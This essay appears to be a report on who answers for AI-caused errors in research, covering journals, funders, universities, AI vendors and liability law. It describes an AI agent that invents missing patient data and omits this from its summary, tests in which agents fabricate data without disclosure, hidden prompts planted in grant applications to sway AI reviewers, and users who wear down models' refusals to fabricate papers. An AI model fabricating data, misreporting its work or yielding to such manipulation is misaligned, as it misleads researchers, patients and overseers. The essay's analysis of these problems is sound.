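Mathematicians have had to face these questions sooner than most, because AI systems now produce results that the people involved could not have found alone. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share of mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In 6% of the August preprints, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reports that about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions by late November.

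Quanta reports that Anthropic lists its model, Claude, as the author of its results, while OpenAI signs as a company. Alper, Barany and colleagues' *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), signed by thousands of mathematicians and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, rejects the first practice and is hard to reconcile with the second. It holds that credit and responsibility "should not be given to automated systems" and that human authors alone are responsible for correctness and for complete and accurate citations. Because AI tools are poor at crediting their sources, authors should search for the earlier work themselves and say so in the paper if they cannot trace it.

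Listing Claude as an author breaks COPE's rule, and a journal that follows COPE would probably reject the paper. The rule does not bind a company that lists Claude as an author of a proof on its own website. ICMJE also tells authors not to cite AI as an author, so a medical researcher who relies on such a proof has no obvious way to cite it.

*What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes a compromise that four theorists tried in February 2026. They posted a paper with a fifth author, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, listed "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. This follows the letter of the journals' rules because the listed author is a person. But a co-author answers for the whole paper, so Weil would have to answer for the physics. If his name was there only to credit the chatbot, it didn't show readers who had checked the calculations.

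A company does better than a model on COPE's test because it can hold copyright, declare interests and issue a correction. In August 2026 OpenAI had to correct its announcement of ten results from its model Astra on problems that it said had seen no progress for at least a decade. Howlett, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reports that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University accused the company of effectively plagiarising a sphere-packing argument from a 2016 paper he had co-written. OpenAI has since changed the wording of its announcement.

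If a professor had signed that paper, Miller could have written to the professor's university, which would have had to assess the allegation under its own rules, but OpenAI has no such body above it. A company's signature also makes it hard to see who did what. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a Cambridge mathematician who examined another of the ten results, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit earlier work properly in the paper, and he blamed the publicity for the exaggeration. If the paper had named its authors, readers could at least have asked the people who wrote the citations.

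It is not always obvious who should be listed as an author. Dahlgren, in *The Leiden Declaration*, asks who the author is when GPT-5.4 Pro solves a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, one person writes the prompt and several experts verify the answer. The journals' method is a workable way to assign responsibility, since anyone willing to vouch for the whole proof can sign it. It is much less helpful for assigning credit, because the person who wrote the prompt may not understand the proof, and the experts who understand it did not find it.

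After an Anthropic mathematician released an AI-generated proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that "no human being can reasonably claim to be responsible for" such a document. It added that the companies' way of producing proofs seemed designed to excuse people from responsibility, and it doubted that any mathematician could be certain the proof was right. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. The objection about responsibility still stands, but it is weaker because readers no longer need a person's word that the theorem is true.

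Readers of a clinical paper still need a person to vouch for its data. No program can tell from the published table whether 40 patients recovered, because that information is in the hospital's files. If the postdoc had listed the agent as an author, readers would have had a useful hint about where the numbers came from, though a sentence in the methods would have told them more. Either way, a person would have to check the file if a doctor asked what happened to one of those patients.

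## What funders and universities demand, and what they answer for

Authors answer to readers for what they sign, and when public money pays for the research, the university usually signs too. Springmann (2026), who runs investigations for NSF's inspector general, told Congress in *Statement of Jennifer A. Springmann* that the university, not the lead researcher, is responsible for everything NSF receives about a grant, from the proposal to the final report. Yet most universities tell researchers that an AI tool's mistakes are the researcher's own. A university can therefore have to explain to a funder work that its own guidance makes the researcher's responsibility.

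### What NIH refuses

Since 25 September 2025, NIH has refused applications if AI substantially developed them or any of their sections, because it does not regard such applications as the applicants' original ideas (NIH notice, 2025). Applicants may still use AI in limited ways to reduce administrative burden, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025).

The same notice capped each lead researcher at six applications a year, because AI had enabled some to submit more than 40 in a single round. In 2024, only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six.

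The NIH policy is aimed at the volume and originality of applications more than at false statements in them. NIH can refuse an AI-written application even if everything in it is true. Submitting a false application written without AI may well be misconduct, but it does not break this rule.

If NIH discovers the AI use after awarding the grant, it can refer the matter to ORI and, without waiting for the result, disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant. ORI would still need to prove every element of misconduct, including state of mind. NIH takes its own measures under the general federal rules for recipients who do not comply with a grant's terms, and its notice does not mention what the applicant knew. A researcher whom ORI clears could still lose the grant, and the university would have to cover any salaries and supplies that NIH disallowed.

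The notice does not define "substantially." NIH plans to use the latest detection technology, but detectors analyze wording, which doesn't show whose idea it expresses. An applicant with an original idea and weak English might get a high detection score, while one who took the idea from a chatbot and wrote it up themselves might get a low one. The rule also gives anyone who used AI heavily a reason not to disclose it.

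Some universities require researchers to certify personally that they have followed the rule. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* (2026) requires lead researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, to certify that an application is their own work and that AI did not substantially develop it. The university can use the certificate to show that it asked, but not to check whether the answer is true.

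### Reviewers and other funders

Funders also restrict how reviewers use AI, partly because an unpublished idea may not stay confidential once pasted into a public chatbot. NIH has barred reviewers from using generative AI since June 2023. NSF's narrower rule, from December 2023, forbids reviewers to upload any part of a proposal to a tool it has not approved. Johri, Ganguly and colleagues quote both rules in a 2025 analysis of university guidance. A reviewer who breaks the NSF rule also breaks a confidentiality pledge, but this is not misconduct unless the reviewer goes on to take the applicant's idea.

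NSF is also less strict than NIH with applicants. It asks them to indicate their use of generative AI in the project description and holds them responsible for the accuracy of whatever the tool wrote.

The European Commission has no comparable ban, and its guidelines are not binding. The fourth version of its *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), published in October, places accountability on researchers and "the institutions with which they are affiliated". The Commission describes its recommendations as existing expectations applied to AI, and laws and funders' own rules take precedence over them. The Commission's notice about the update, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026), lists new advice on AI agents and fuller advice on peer review and evaluating proposals.

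Naming both researchers and institutions leaves open how they share responsibility. In the previous edition, from May 2026, the European Commission gave them different jobs. It asked research organisations to train staff at every career level, especially in verifying output, and to track how their people use generative AI. It also asked them to run AI tools that they govern themselves where possible, and to make researchers feel safe disclosing AI use. Researchers remained "ultimately responsible" for the scientific output.

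In the May edition, the Commission asked funders to have applicants declare substantial AI use and to make sure they can do so without fear of disadvantage. An applicant whose chatbot had reviewed the literature and suggested the hypothesis could say so to a funder that followed this advice, but the same statement might lead NIH to reject the application.

The Commission also advised funders to keep generative AI out of the scientific assessment of proposals and to watch for hidden prompts, which are instructions that an applicant conceals in a document to get a favourable verdict from an AI tool. Funders remain fully responsible for their own use of AI, and they make the same mistakes as applicants. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reports a ruling against HHS over its calls for grant applications, which cited fake studies and misread real ones. Part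 93 would probably not apply, because a call for applications is not itself research.

In December 2023, China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued guidelines on responsible research that were stricter about applications. Under them, researchers should not use generative AI to produce application materials directly, list it as a co-author, or use references it generated without verifying them. The advice on references applies whether or not a reference counts as data, a question that divides American commentators. Guidelines of this kind describe good conduct but carry no penalties of their own.

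### From a funder's rule to a misconduct finding

HHS counts funding agencies' requirements among accepted practices, so breaking a funder's AI rule can meet one of the conditions for a misconduct finding, but not the others.

If a professor has a chatbot draft a whole NIH application, and the draft is accurate and copies nobody, the professor has departed from accepted practice but has not fabricated, falsified or plagiarised anything. NIH can refuse the application or end the grant, but ORI cannot pursue the matter as research misconduct. If the chatbot invented a pilot study and the professor submitted it, the application contains fabricated results, and NIH's rule makes it easy to prove that the professor departed from accepted practice. The university would still have to show that the professor was at least reckless.

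NIH's rule also helps a little to show that a researcher knew of the risk, because the notice warns that using AI may lead to plagiarism, fabricated citations and other misconduct. A professor who signed a certificate like UCSF's would struggle to claim ignorance of the rule. But ORI wants evidence that the respondent knew of the risk in the particular circumstances, and a warning about fabricated citations is quite different from a warning about invented pilot studies.

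In the hypothetical case, NIH's rule does not help the university, because it covers applications and the postdoc used the agent to clean data. The committee would have to look for the accepted practice in the norms of the field, which researchers have only begun to write down. In computing, *Verona Declaration on the Use of Generative AI in Computing Research* (Zerbato, 2026) states that researchers must be able to justify their claims, assess the evidence and explain their methods, which it calls "epistemic control". A postdoc who could not say where 40 outcomes came from clearly lacked it. But a November 2026 declaration by computing researchers is weak evidence of what medical researchers accepted when the postdoc submitted the paper. The European guidelines are somewhat better evidence, because they cover all fields and first appeared in 2024.

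### False claims

The False Claims Act, under which Dana-Farber paid its $15 million, puts the largest sums at risk. In testimony titled *Statement for the Record*, Jenny (2026), the Justice Department lawyer who supervises the act's enforcement, explains how it applies to research. A grant application or a request to draw down grant money can be a claim, and a claim can be false because of what it states or omits. The falsehood must be material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. The recipient must also have acted with at least reckless disregard, so negligence is not enough.

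The act's definition of knowledge also includes deliberate ignorance, so it may cover some people whom Part 93 does not. A lead researcher who avoids learning how an agent handles missing data, so that they can plead ignorance later, has a possible defence to a misconduct charge but a much weaker one under the act.

There seems to be no public False Claims Act case about AI-made grant content. Jenny lists undisclosed foreign funding, falsified data and images, and poor cybersecurity as the department's recent priorities in research, and does not mention AI. Whistleblowers file their suits under seal, so a case could exist without the public knowing. The act applies regardless of the tool used. The department has several active investigations into falsified or manipulated images in grant applications, and it would not matter legally whether someone made them with an image generator or by hand.

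The Dana-Farber case shows how misrepresentations in a journal article can lead to allegations under the False Claims Act. According to WilmerHale's *Recent False Claims Act Settlement Highlights the Importance of Vetting* (2025), the government contended that the institute had falsely certified compliance with its grant terms and obtained grants through misleading statements. Jenny adds that one of its researchers received four NIH grants after submitting applications that discussed a journal article containing misrepresentations.

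The supervisor in the invented case could do the same by citing the paper in an application to renew the grant. Suppose NIH pays $400,000 that it would otherwise have refused. The government's loss is at most $400,000, and a court would take account of any value NIH received from the research. The act triples the loss, to as much as $1.2 million, and adds penalties. If the colleague who found the agent's log filed the suit, they could receive 15% to 30% of the recovery, or up to $360,000. The university could be sued years later, because the government may have up to ten years to file.

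Springmann notes that research misconduct by itself leads to a violation of the act only on infrequent or egregious occasions. *House Science Republicans Examine Grant Fraud* (Zhang, 2026) reports Jenny's testimony that falsified research data and images at universities accounted for $15 million of the $6.8 billion recovered in a year. The Dana-Farber settlement alone was $15 million. Some public universities also claim sovereign immunity, arguing that the government cannot sue them because they are an arm of their state. Springmann has asked Congress to require universities to waive immunity when they accept federal grants. Without that change, a private hospital may have to pay under the act for conduct that a state university would not have to pay for.

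Invented references would seldom justify a lawsuit, because few could have changed a funding decision. A false statement that AI did not substantially develop an application would be a stronger basis for one. NIH has announced that it refuses applications substantially developed by AI, so the government could easily argue that the statement mattered. If the researcher lied to the university, which then submitted the application in good faith, the researcher would have caused the false claim and the university would have a defence.

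| Consequence | What the government must show | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct finding | Fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, a significant departure from accepted practices, and at least recklessness | The researcher |
| Disallowed costs, suspension or termination | A failure to comply with the grant's terms | The university and the staff whom the grant pays |
| False Claims Act damages | A material false claim and at least reckless disregard | Mostly the university, sometimes the researcher |

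### What universities tell their researchers

Universities have responded to these risks mainly with guidance, and two studies have examined what it contains. In July and August 2024, Johri and colleagues searched for public guidance on generative AI in research at the 146 American universities with the highest level of research activity, and found it at 30. They coded each university's documents by topic and checked that different coders agreed.

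Of the 30 universities, 28 left it to researchers to decide whether to use generative AI, and 24 referred them to rules from funders, publishers or government. Twenty named who would be accountable for its use, but only seven of those also advised lead researchers on explaining responsible use to their staff. Johri and colleagues conclude that the guidance "places the onus of compliance on individual researchers". This is a judgement about the documents as a whole, but the counts are consistent with it.

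The study also bears on which risks researchers can claim they didn't know about. Twenty-seven universities warned that the tools' output could be inaccurate, but only 16 mentioned that it could be fabricated. Following some of the universities' advice could get a researcher into trouble. Duke told its researchers to "treat the AI as the author and cite appropriately", whereas the medical journal editors' committee tells authors not to cite AI as an author.

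The British evidence is a year newer. *Review and Analysis of UK Institutional Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use* (Uttley, 2026), written for the UK Committee on Research Integrity, covers guidance that 44 universities and 23 national bodies, such as funders and academies, had published by September 2025.

| Public guidance at 44 UK universities | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Focused on teaching and student assessment | 27 | 61% |
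| Separate guidance or policy for research | 12 | 27% |
| Detailed help for researchers in building skills | 6 | 14% |
| Position statement, strategy, policy and detailed guidance together | 1 | 2% |

Eighteen of the 23 national bodies had published something on AI in research, so researchers were more likely to find advice from a national body than from their own employer. Universities that published guidance agreed that human researchers keep ultimate responsibility, but disagreed about how much AI use a researcher must declare. Departments within one university sometimes applied the rules differently. Under the guidance, university leaders were responsible for strategy and consistent policy, where failures are much harder to see than in an analysis of 200 patients.

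Both studies covered only public documents, so a university that appears to have no guidance may have some behind a login. The American sample also left out every university without public guidance, so it cannot show how common it was to have none. Many universities have probably written more guidance since.

### The case against the university

Universities do much to create the conditions in which AI errors get published. They buy the tools, as Dartmouth did when it gave its campus access to Claude. They decide what training to offer, and hire and promote people partly for what they publish. Northwestern University lists "significant pressure to publish both rapidly and frequently" among the causes of the worldwide rise in retractions.

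Universities also investigate themselves. A university that upholds an allegation may have to repay grant money, which gives it a reason not to find misconduct. If it does find misconduct, blaming one careless postdoc is easier than reporting that its own training was useless. Part 93 requires the committee to name who committed the misconduct, but not to assess whether the university had prepared that person for the work. ORI reviews the investigation but seldom makes its own findings. NSF has its own investigators, but a member of Congress raised reports that its inspector general's office had lost staff and could no longer investigate misconduct independently. According to Zhang, Springmann answered that the office had "pivoted" and still complied with NSF's rules.

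In its investigations of hidden foreign funding, Springmann's office first pursued individual researchers, then moved on to universities when it found that they often knew about the money. Stanford paid $1.9 million to resolve allegations that its proposals had left out foreign support for 12 faculty members. That many omissions at one university would suggest a problem with its checks rather than one researcher's personal failing. If a dozen laboratories on one campus reported invented values from an AI agent that the university had supplied, an investigator could reasonably ask whether something was wrong with its training on AI use.

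The usual reply is that sharing blame makes individuals less careful. Only the postdoc and a few colleagues could compare 20 patients with the hospital files. If they could blame poor training, they would have less reason to check or to ask for training. The Danish grant application, where nobody answered for the eight invented references, illustrates this risk.

The reply is right about excuses but not about blame in general, because blaming one party more does not require blaming another less. Penalizing a university for poor oversight does not in itself make its researchers less culpable. The Norwegian commission recommended better training but refused to go easier on the doctoral candidate who had lacked contact with the campus. Researchers become less careful only when the institution's failure reduces what they have to answer for.

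In the United States, a lack of training already makes it harder to hold a researcher responsible, because an untrained researcher can more credibly deny knowing of the risk. Part 93 does not penalize the university for failing to train. The argument for holding the university responsible is therefore strongest where the researcher has the best excuse. In such a case, there may be no culpable individual who would become less careful because the university shares the blame.

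The case against universities is stronger on training and purchasing than on publication pressure. The pressure is real, but funders and journals reward output too, and most researchers under the same pressure do not report data they have not checked. It would also be very hard to prove that pressure caused a particular false table. Training and purchasing leave records, so a committee can establish whether the university bought the agent, what it told the laboratory about it, and whether the promised course took place.

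It is also uncertain whether financial penalties change how universities behave. At the hearing, Representative Mike Haridopolos complained that Duke, which paid $112 million in 2019 to settle a research misconduct case, still wins large federal grants. Jenny replied that the sums are substantial and that the publicity also hurts. Neither offered evidence about what the payments had changed. The payments also come out of a budget that funds the work of people who did nothing wrong.

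### The postdoc's university

Suppose the university bought the agent, installed it in the supervisor's laboratory and offered no training. The postdoc, new to such tools, never saw the 40 blanks and trusted the summary. A federal misconduct finding against the postdoc is unlikely. The university's failure contributed more to the false paper than anything the postdoc did, but no misconduct committee is responsible for making that finding. NIH could ask for money back if it found a breach of the grant's terms. The False Claims Act would probably not apply, because negligent training is not reckless disregard.

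Now suppose the university ran a course on checking AI output, warned that agents fill gaps with invented values, and gave the laboratory access to a statistician. The postdoc attended the course but checked none of the AI's output. The university has done most of what the European Commission asks, so the case against it is weak. The postdoc was reckless, having known of the risk and ignored it.

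In both versions, the university's position changes when the colleague's letter arrives with the agent's log. Until then, its administrators could honestly say they believed the paper, but now they know that one outcome in five may be false. If they let the supervisor's renewal application go to NIH still claiming 200 complete patients, they would be signing off on a claim they had reason to doubt, and how well they had trained the postdoc would no longer matter.

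## Whether companies that supply AI tools share responsibility

The agent in the invented case made up 40 outcomes and did not mention them in its summary, but the company that built it has not been part of any of the proceedings so far. Part 93 covers accusations against individuals and places duties on institutions, and the company is neither.

### Why misconduct rules stop at the customer

HHS defines a respondent as "the individual" whom an allegation concerns. The same regulation elsewhere uses "person", which includes corporations, so the choice of "individual" seems deliberate. Neither a university nor ORI can name a company as the respondent.

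An institution, by contrast, can be a company. HHS defines it as "any person that applies for or receives PHS support" for biomedical or behavioural research and gives industrial laboratories as an example. An AI company that won an NIH grant to test its agent on patients' records would have to adopt a misconduct policy and investigate allegations against its own staff. Selling software to a university does not create these duties. HHS does count money paid through contracts under a grant as support, so the definition, read literally, could cover a supplier that a laboratory pays from its grant. But it would then also require microscope sellers paid the same way to have misconduct policies, which HHS can hardly have meant.

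Research misconduct rules also don't reach the company's employees in practice. Suppose an engineer released the agent knowing that it fills gaps with invented values. The engineer was indifferent to a known risk of fabrication but did not propose, perform, review or report any research. The inexperienced postdoc did report research but did not know of the risk. A misconduct finding requires the same person to have committed the act and had the required state of mind, and neither of them meets both conditions.

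### What users agree to

That leaves ordinary law, beginning with the contract. OpenAI and Anthropic both leave nearly all of the risk with the user. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individual users outside Europe, and its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, add rules for agents. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) apply to individual users of Claude.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
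|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Users must evaluate output before they use or share it | Users should not rely on output without independently confirming it |
| What agents do | The user is responsible and must provide suitable oversight | The user is responsible, including for data processing |
| The most the company will pay | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more |
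| Who covers the company's costs if an outsider sues it over someone's use | Business users | Any user |

The supervisor's renewal grant in the earlier example was worth $400,000, but a postdoc who paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. Google's 2024 general terms set a similar limit of $200 or a year's fees. These limits apply only as far as local law allows.

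Universities usually buy AI tools under business contracts, but the rule on accuracy is much the same. OpenAI makes business customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they are accurate.

OpenAI does accept one risk for universities that use its education product. It will cover claims that the tool's output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless the university should have known of the problem or ignored the citation features. A university could therefore get help if an agent copied paragraphs from another team's article and the publisher sued, but not if an agent invented 40 outcomes, because those infringe nobody's rights.

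The table's last row matters when the person suing never agreed to the terms. If a patient harmed by the false paper sued Anthropic, the company's consumer terms would let it pass the cost on to the postdoc.

### What the companies forbid

The companies also ban fraud. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "academic dishonesty", deceit and fraud. An earlier Anthropic policy also used the phrase "academic dishonesty". Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* prohibits plagiarism, spreading false or misleading information on science or health, and submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution".

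Anthropic's last rule is stricter than Part 93, because it seems to cover undeclared AI writing even in an accurate paper. The penalties are mild, as Anthropic may warn users, limit their use or close their accounts. Google also uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, including fraud, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

Universities can adopt these policies as their own rules. The University of California, Davis' *UC Terms of Use for OpenAI Services* prohibits people at the university from using the services in ways that violate OpenAI's policies, so a researcher who breaks the company's rules may also have to answer to the university.

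All of these rules regulate the user, so they help against someone who asks for a fake dataset but not when an honest user's agent makes one up.

### Product liability in the European Union

A company's terms cannot bind a patient who never agreed to them, and European law is about to give injured people a stronger claim. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, whether or not they were careless. It counts software as a product, and its March 2024 text names AI systems as an example (European Union, 2024).

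The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, and some guides still give that date, including one from the law-firm blog Product Law Perspective (2026), but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it. Older products stay under the previous rules unless they are substantially modified. Companies often replace the models behind their tools, but a routine update may not count as a substantial modification. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a change counts only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also affects the hazard.

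The directive does little for researchers, because it compensates only people, not organisations, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes

A retraction or a lost grant is none of these. An agent that writes invented values into 40 blank cells has arguably corrupted the data, but a clinical dataset is professional data and is therefore excluded. A university that repays NIH has no claim either, because it is not a natural person.

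A patient has a better case. Suppose a doctor in Denmark relies on the false paper, prescribes the wrong drug and injures someone. The company could not reduce its liability by blaming the postdoc for not checking, because the directive rules out reductions for a third party's act or omission. Nor could it rely on its terms of service against the patient. If the patient made a plausible case, a court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs it held. If the company did not, the court would presume that the product was defective, though the company could try to rebut this.

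The patient would still have to show that the agent's error led to the injury by way of a paper and a doctor's decision. Another, older obstacle is that EU law does not treat information as a product. A newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

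The AI company would argue that 40 false numbers are also just information. The patient could answer that the agent is software that altered a dataset, and that the Union included software in the new directive because it can cause damage "through its execution". This answer seems stronger for an agent than for a chatbot that only gave bad advice. No court has yet had the chance to apply the directive to either.

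### Negligence and false statements

The directive leaves national contract and negligence law in place. A researcher or university that has lost money would therefore have to show that the company was careless or made a false statement that they reasonably relied on. Courts have begun to decide such disputes over chatbots, though mostly outside research.

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$650 in damages. It rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline had put the chatbot on its website to answer questions about its fares, so the passenger had good reason to believe the answer.

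The maker of a general chatbot is in a stronger position. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court dismissed a radio host's defamation claim after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. The court relied on OpenAI's warnings about errors and on the fact that the journalist quickly found out the statement was false. It also saw no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent.

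A researcher who publishes an unchecked reference is closer to the journalist than to the passenger, because the company had warned that output can be wrong and the researcher could have looked the work up. American courts also often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, which make up most of what a researcher or university loses when a paper fails. When lawyers have filed invented citations, judges have punished the lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

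The agent's summary in the hypothetical case is harder to classify. Unlike a chatbot describing a legal case, the agent was reporting what it had just done. The company that designed it is better placed than anyone to make that report accurate, much as Air Canada was best placed to describe its own fares accurately. But the warnings in the terms also cover agents' actions, and the log was accurate, so a court might well find that the postdoc should have read the log.

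### Do the tools refuse to help with fraud?

How often AI models refuse requests for fraud is one measure of what the companies that supply them could do. Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher acting in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, tested 13 models, according to Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*. They used five classes of request, ranging from the mildest, from a curious amateur with a theory of gravity, to the worst, from someone who wanted to post junk papers under a competitor's name. Another model judged how much each reply helped.

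GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when the simulated user asked only once. When the user kept replying with phrases such as "can you tell me more", all 13 models eventually helped with some of the requests. Versions of Claude resisted repeated requests best, while versions of Grok and early versions of GPT did worst. In one exchange, Grok-4 complied with a request to write a machine learning paper with invented benchmark results.

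These results have two weaknesses. "Helping" included giving information that the user could later misuse, so it covers much more than writing a fake paper. Claude Code, an Anthropic product, did most of the work of designing and running the test, in which Anthropic's models came first. Anthropic ran a similar test with a stricter measure, which counted only content that someone could use fraudulently. Claude Opus 4.6 produced such content about 1% of the time, and Grok-3 more than 30% of the time.

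*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) is a larger test by a university team. It covers 270 scenarios, such as fabricating data or hiding contrary evidence, with each misconduct request worded in four ways, from blatant to heavily disguised. The team gave these requests, and a harmless version of each, to 16 models from six companies. The models refused 79.4% of the most blatant requests but only 28.3% of the most disguised. They refused blatant requests less often when the user presented the misconduct as a shortcut under pressure (71.6%) than when the user was openly dishonest (76.2%).

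A model that helps honest people may fail on some disguised requests, because a vague request to play down an inconvenient finding could come from an honest or a dishonest person. The test also used single exchanges, not agents working on long tasks. Even so, newer models usually refused more often than older ones, and refusal rates differed widely between companies, so the refusal rate depends at least partly on how a company builds its model.

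A determined user can usually get past a refusal. In *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher describes getting Claude Opus 4.6 to fabricate a convincing paper after a few refusals and some discussion. This was one informal attempt, but it shows why a model that refuses most such requests stops careless users better than persistent ones.

Training a model to refuse improper requests would not have helped in the invented case, because the postdoc made none. The models that Yang and colleagues tested also made up data without being asked. A company could therefore train its model to refuse every request for fake data and still sell an agent that makes up missing data.

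### Chatbots and research agents

A company that sells a research tool knows what the tool is for and can build in suitable checks, whereas the company behind a general chatbot cannot know whether a user wants a poem or a clinical analysis.

Tay, who heads data services at the library of Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit. The tools almost never invented a reference, because they retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code rather than the language model. They still got small details wrong and sometimes cited real papers for claims those papers do not support. Companies have therefore largely solved the problem of invented references in academic search tools, but more general tools still produce them.

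Makers of autonomous research systems also promise more. In November 2025, Edison Scientific launched Kosmos as an "AI scientist" that takes a dataset and a goal and returns a report. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener and colleagues wrote that collaborators equated a single run with about six months of their own work, and that independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in the system's reports accurate.

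The claim about six months of work makes it harder to argue that users can check everything, since nobody buys that much work in order to repeat it. Having told customers that about one statement in five may be wrong helps the company in court. It would also help a university prove that a researcher who had read the paper and published an unchecked report knew of the risk.

If one company builds a research agent on another's model, an injured person in Europe may be able to claim against both. The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable, along with the manufacturer of any component that caused the defect.

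Contract terms have moved toward making users responsible. OpenAI requires users of its agents to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", so users must supervise more closely when the stakes are higher. But supervision becomes harder as the agent does more of the work alone.

### The case for provider duties

The best argument for giving companies duties is that they can often prevent an error for all their users at once. When Yang and colleagues removed the pressure to finish from the prompt in their tests, most of the undisclosed fabrication disappeared. Any company could test a similar change in its agent's default instructions. Without such a fix, thousands of researchers must each catch the same fault, and some will miss it.

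Companies also often hold logs that a university cannot access. They already monitor their services for misuse, so they learn about recurring faults before any single laboratory can. At present they lose little beyond some reputation when a customer publishes invented data. A duty that cost them money would give them a reason to work on faults that users rarely notice, such as a summary that omits events recorded in the log.

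### The case against

Opponents of holding companies responsible argue that the user decides what the output is for. A user might request forty plausible patient outcomes to test statistical software or to fabricate data for a clinical paper, and the company may see the same request in both cases. If it had to answer for every misuse, it would probably refuse many honest requests.

Researchers who use an AI tool can also check their work against records the company does not have, such as hospital files. They get the credit for the paper and have promised a journal that it is sound, while the company has made no promise to readers.

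Strict duties might also miss the worst offenders. Anyone can download a capable model and run it on their own computer, where no company monitors its use. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so someone planning fraud could choose a tool it doesn't cover. This objection hardly applies to honest researchers, who will mostly keep using the tools their university provides.

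The two sides are partly discussing different errors. One is a false record of what happened, such as whether a patient recovered, which the researcher can check and the company cannot. The other is an AI agent filling in missing data without saying so, and the company can make the agent report this every time. The case for giving companies a duty to prevent errors is strong for the second kind and weak for the first. Such a duty need not excuse the researcher, just as better training by a university does not.

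### The company in the invented case

The agent invented values and then left them out of its summary. The postdoc had ways to catch the invented values. The omission is mostly the company's responsibility, because the postdoc gave no instruction that called for it and a better-designed agent would have listed every value it filled in.

Under current law, the company would probably not have to pay for a university's lost grant or a patient's injury. A university suing over the grant would have to overcome the contract, the warnings and the log. An injured patient in Europe has the most promising claim, if the new directive applies to the agent.

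Some changes to the facts would weaken the company's position. If it had advertised that the agent reports every change to a dataset, the postdoc would have had reason to trust the summary, and the university could argue misrepresentation despite the general warnings. If ten laboratories had already complained about the same fault and the company had changed nothing, a claimant would have evidence of carelessness. In Europe, if the company still controlled the software and had failed to supply a necessary safety update, it could not escape liability to an injured patient by showing that the agent became unsafe only after its release.

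## Proposed reforms

A postdoc who trusted the agent's summary and had no reason to doubt it would probably escape a federal misconduct finding. Nobody would penalise the university for poor training, and the company that sold the agent would seldom have to pay. Most reformers want at least one of the three to bear more responsibility. Others worry that ordinary carelessness with a new tool will be treated as fraud.

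### Standards set in advance

Kayte Spector-Bagdady, a lawyer and bioethicist at the University of Michigan, would hold researchers to community standards for generative AI whether or not anything went wrong. In her example, the accepted practice is to disclose that an AI tool generated a figure. A researcher who did not disclose this would face a response even if nobody could prove fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

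Spector-Bagdady models her proposal on the federal regulation of experiments on people. Under those rules, a researcher who enrols people without the required consent has committed a violation even if nobody gets hurt, whereas a patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show an injury. Misconduct rules apply only after something has gone wrong, and mainly to people who acted intentionally. She thinks AI weakens that approach. Tools that invent data and copy text will make unintentional falsehoods more common, and deliberate fraud will be harder to prove because a generated dataset can look authentic even to experts.

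She also points out that clearing a researcher does not undo the damage. In 1986 Thereza Imanishi-Kari, David Baltimore and colleagues published a paper in *Cell*. Margot O'Toole, a junior biologist, soon challenged its data. The authors retracted the paper in 1991 because poor record-keeping had led to errors. Investigators eventually cleared them of misconduct, but O'Toole had spent a year trying to replicate the work, and other researchers had built on it.

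The 1989 federal definition of misconduct included "other practices that seriously deviate" from accepted ones, which might have covered an undisclosed AI-generated figure. The current definition has no such clause. Spector-Bagdady sees a new opportunity in HHS's 2024 definition of accepted practices, because someone must establish what those practices are before it can be applied.

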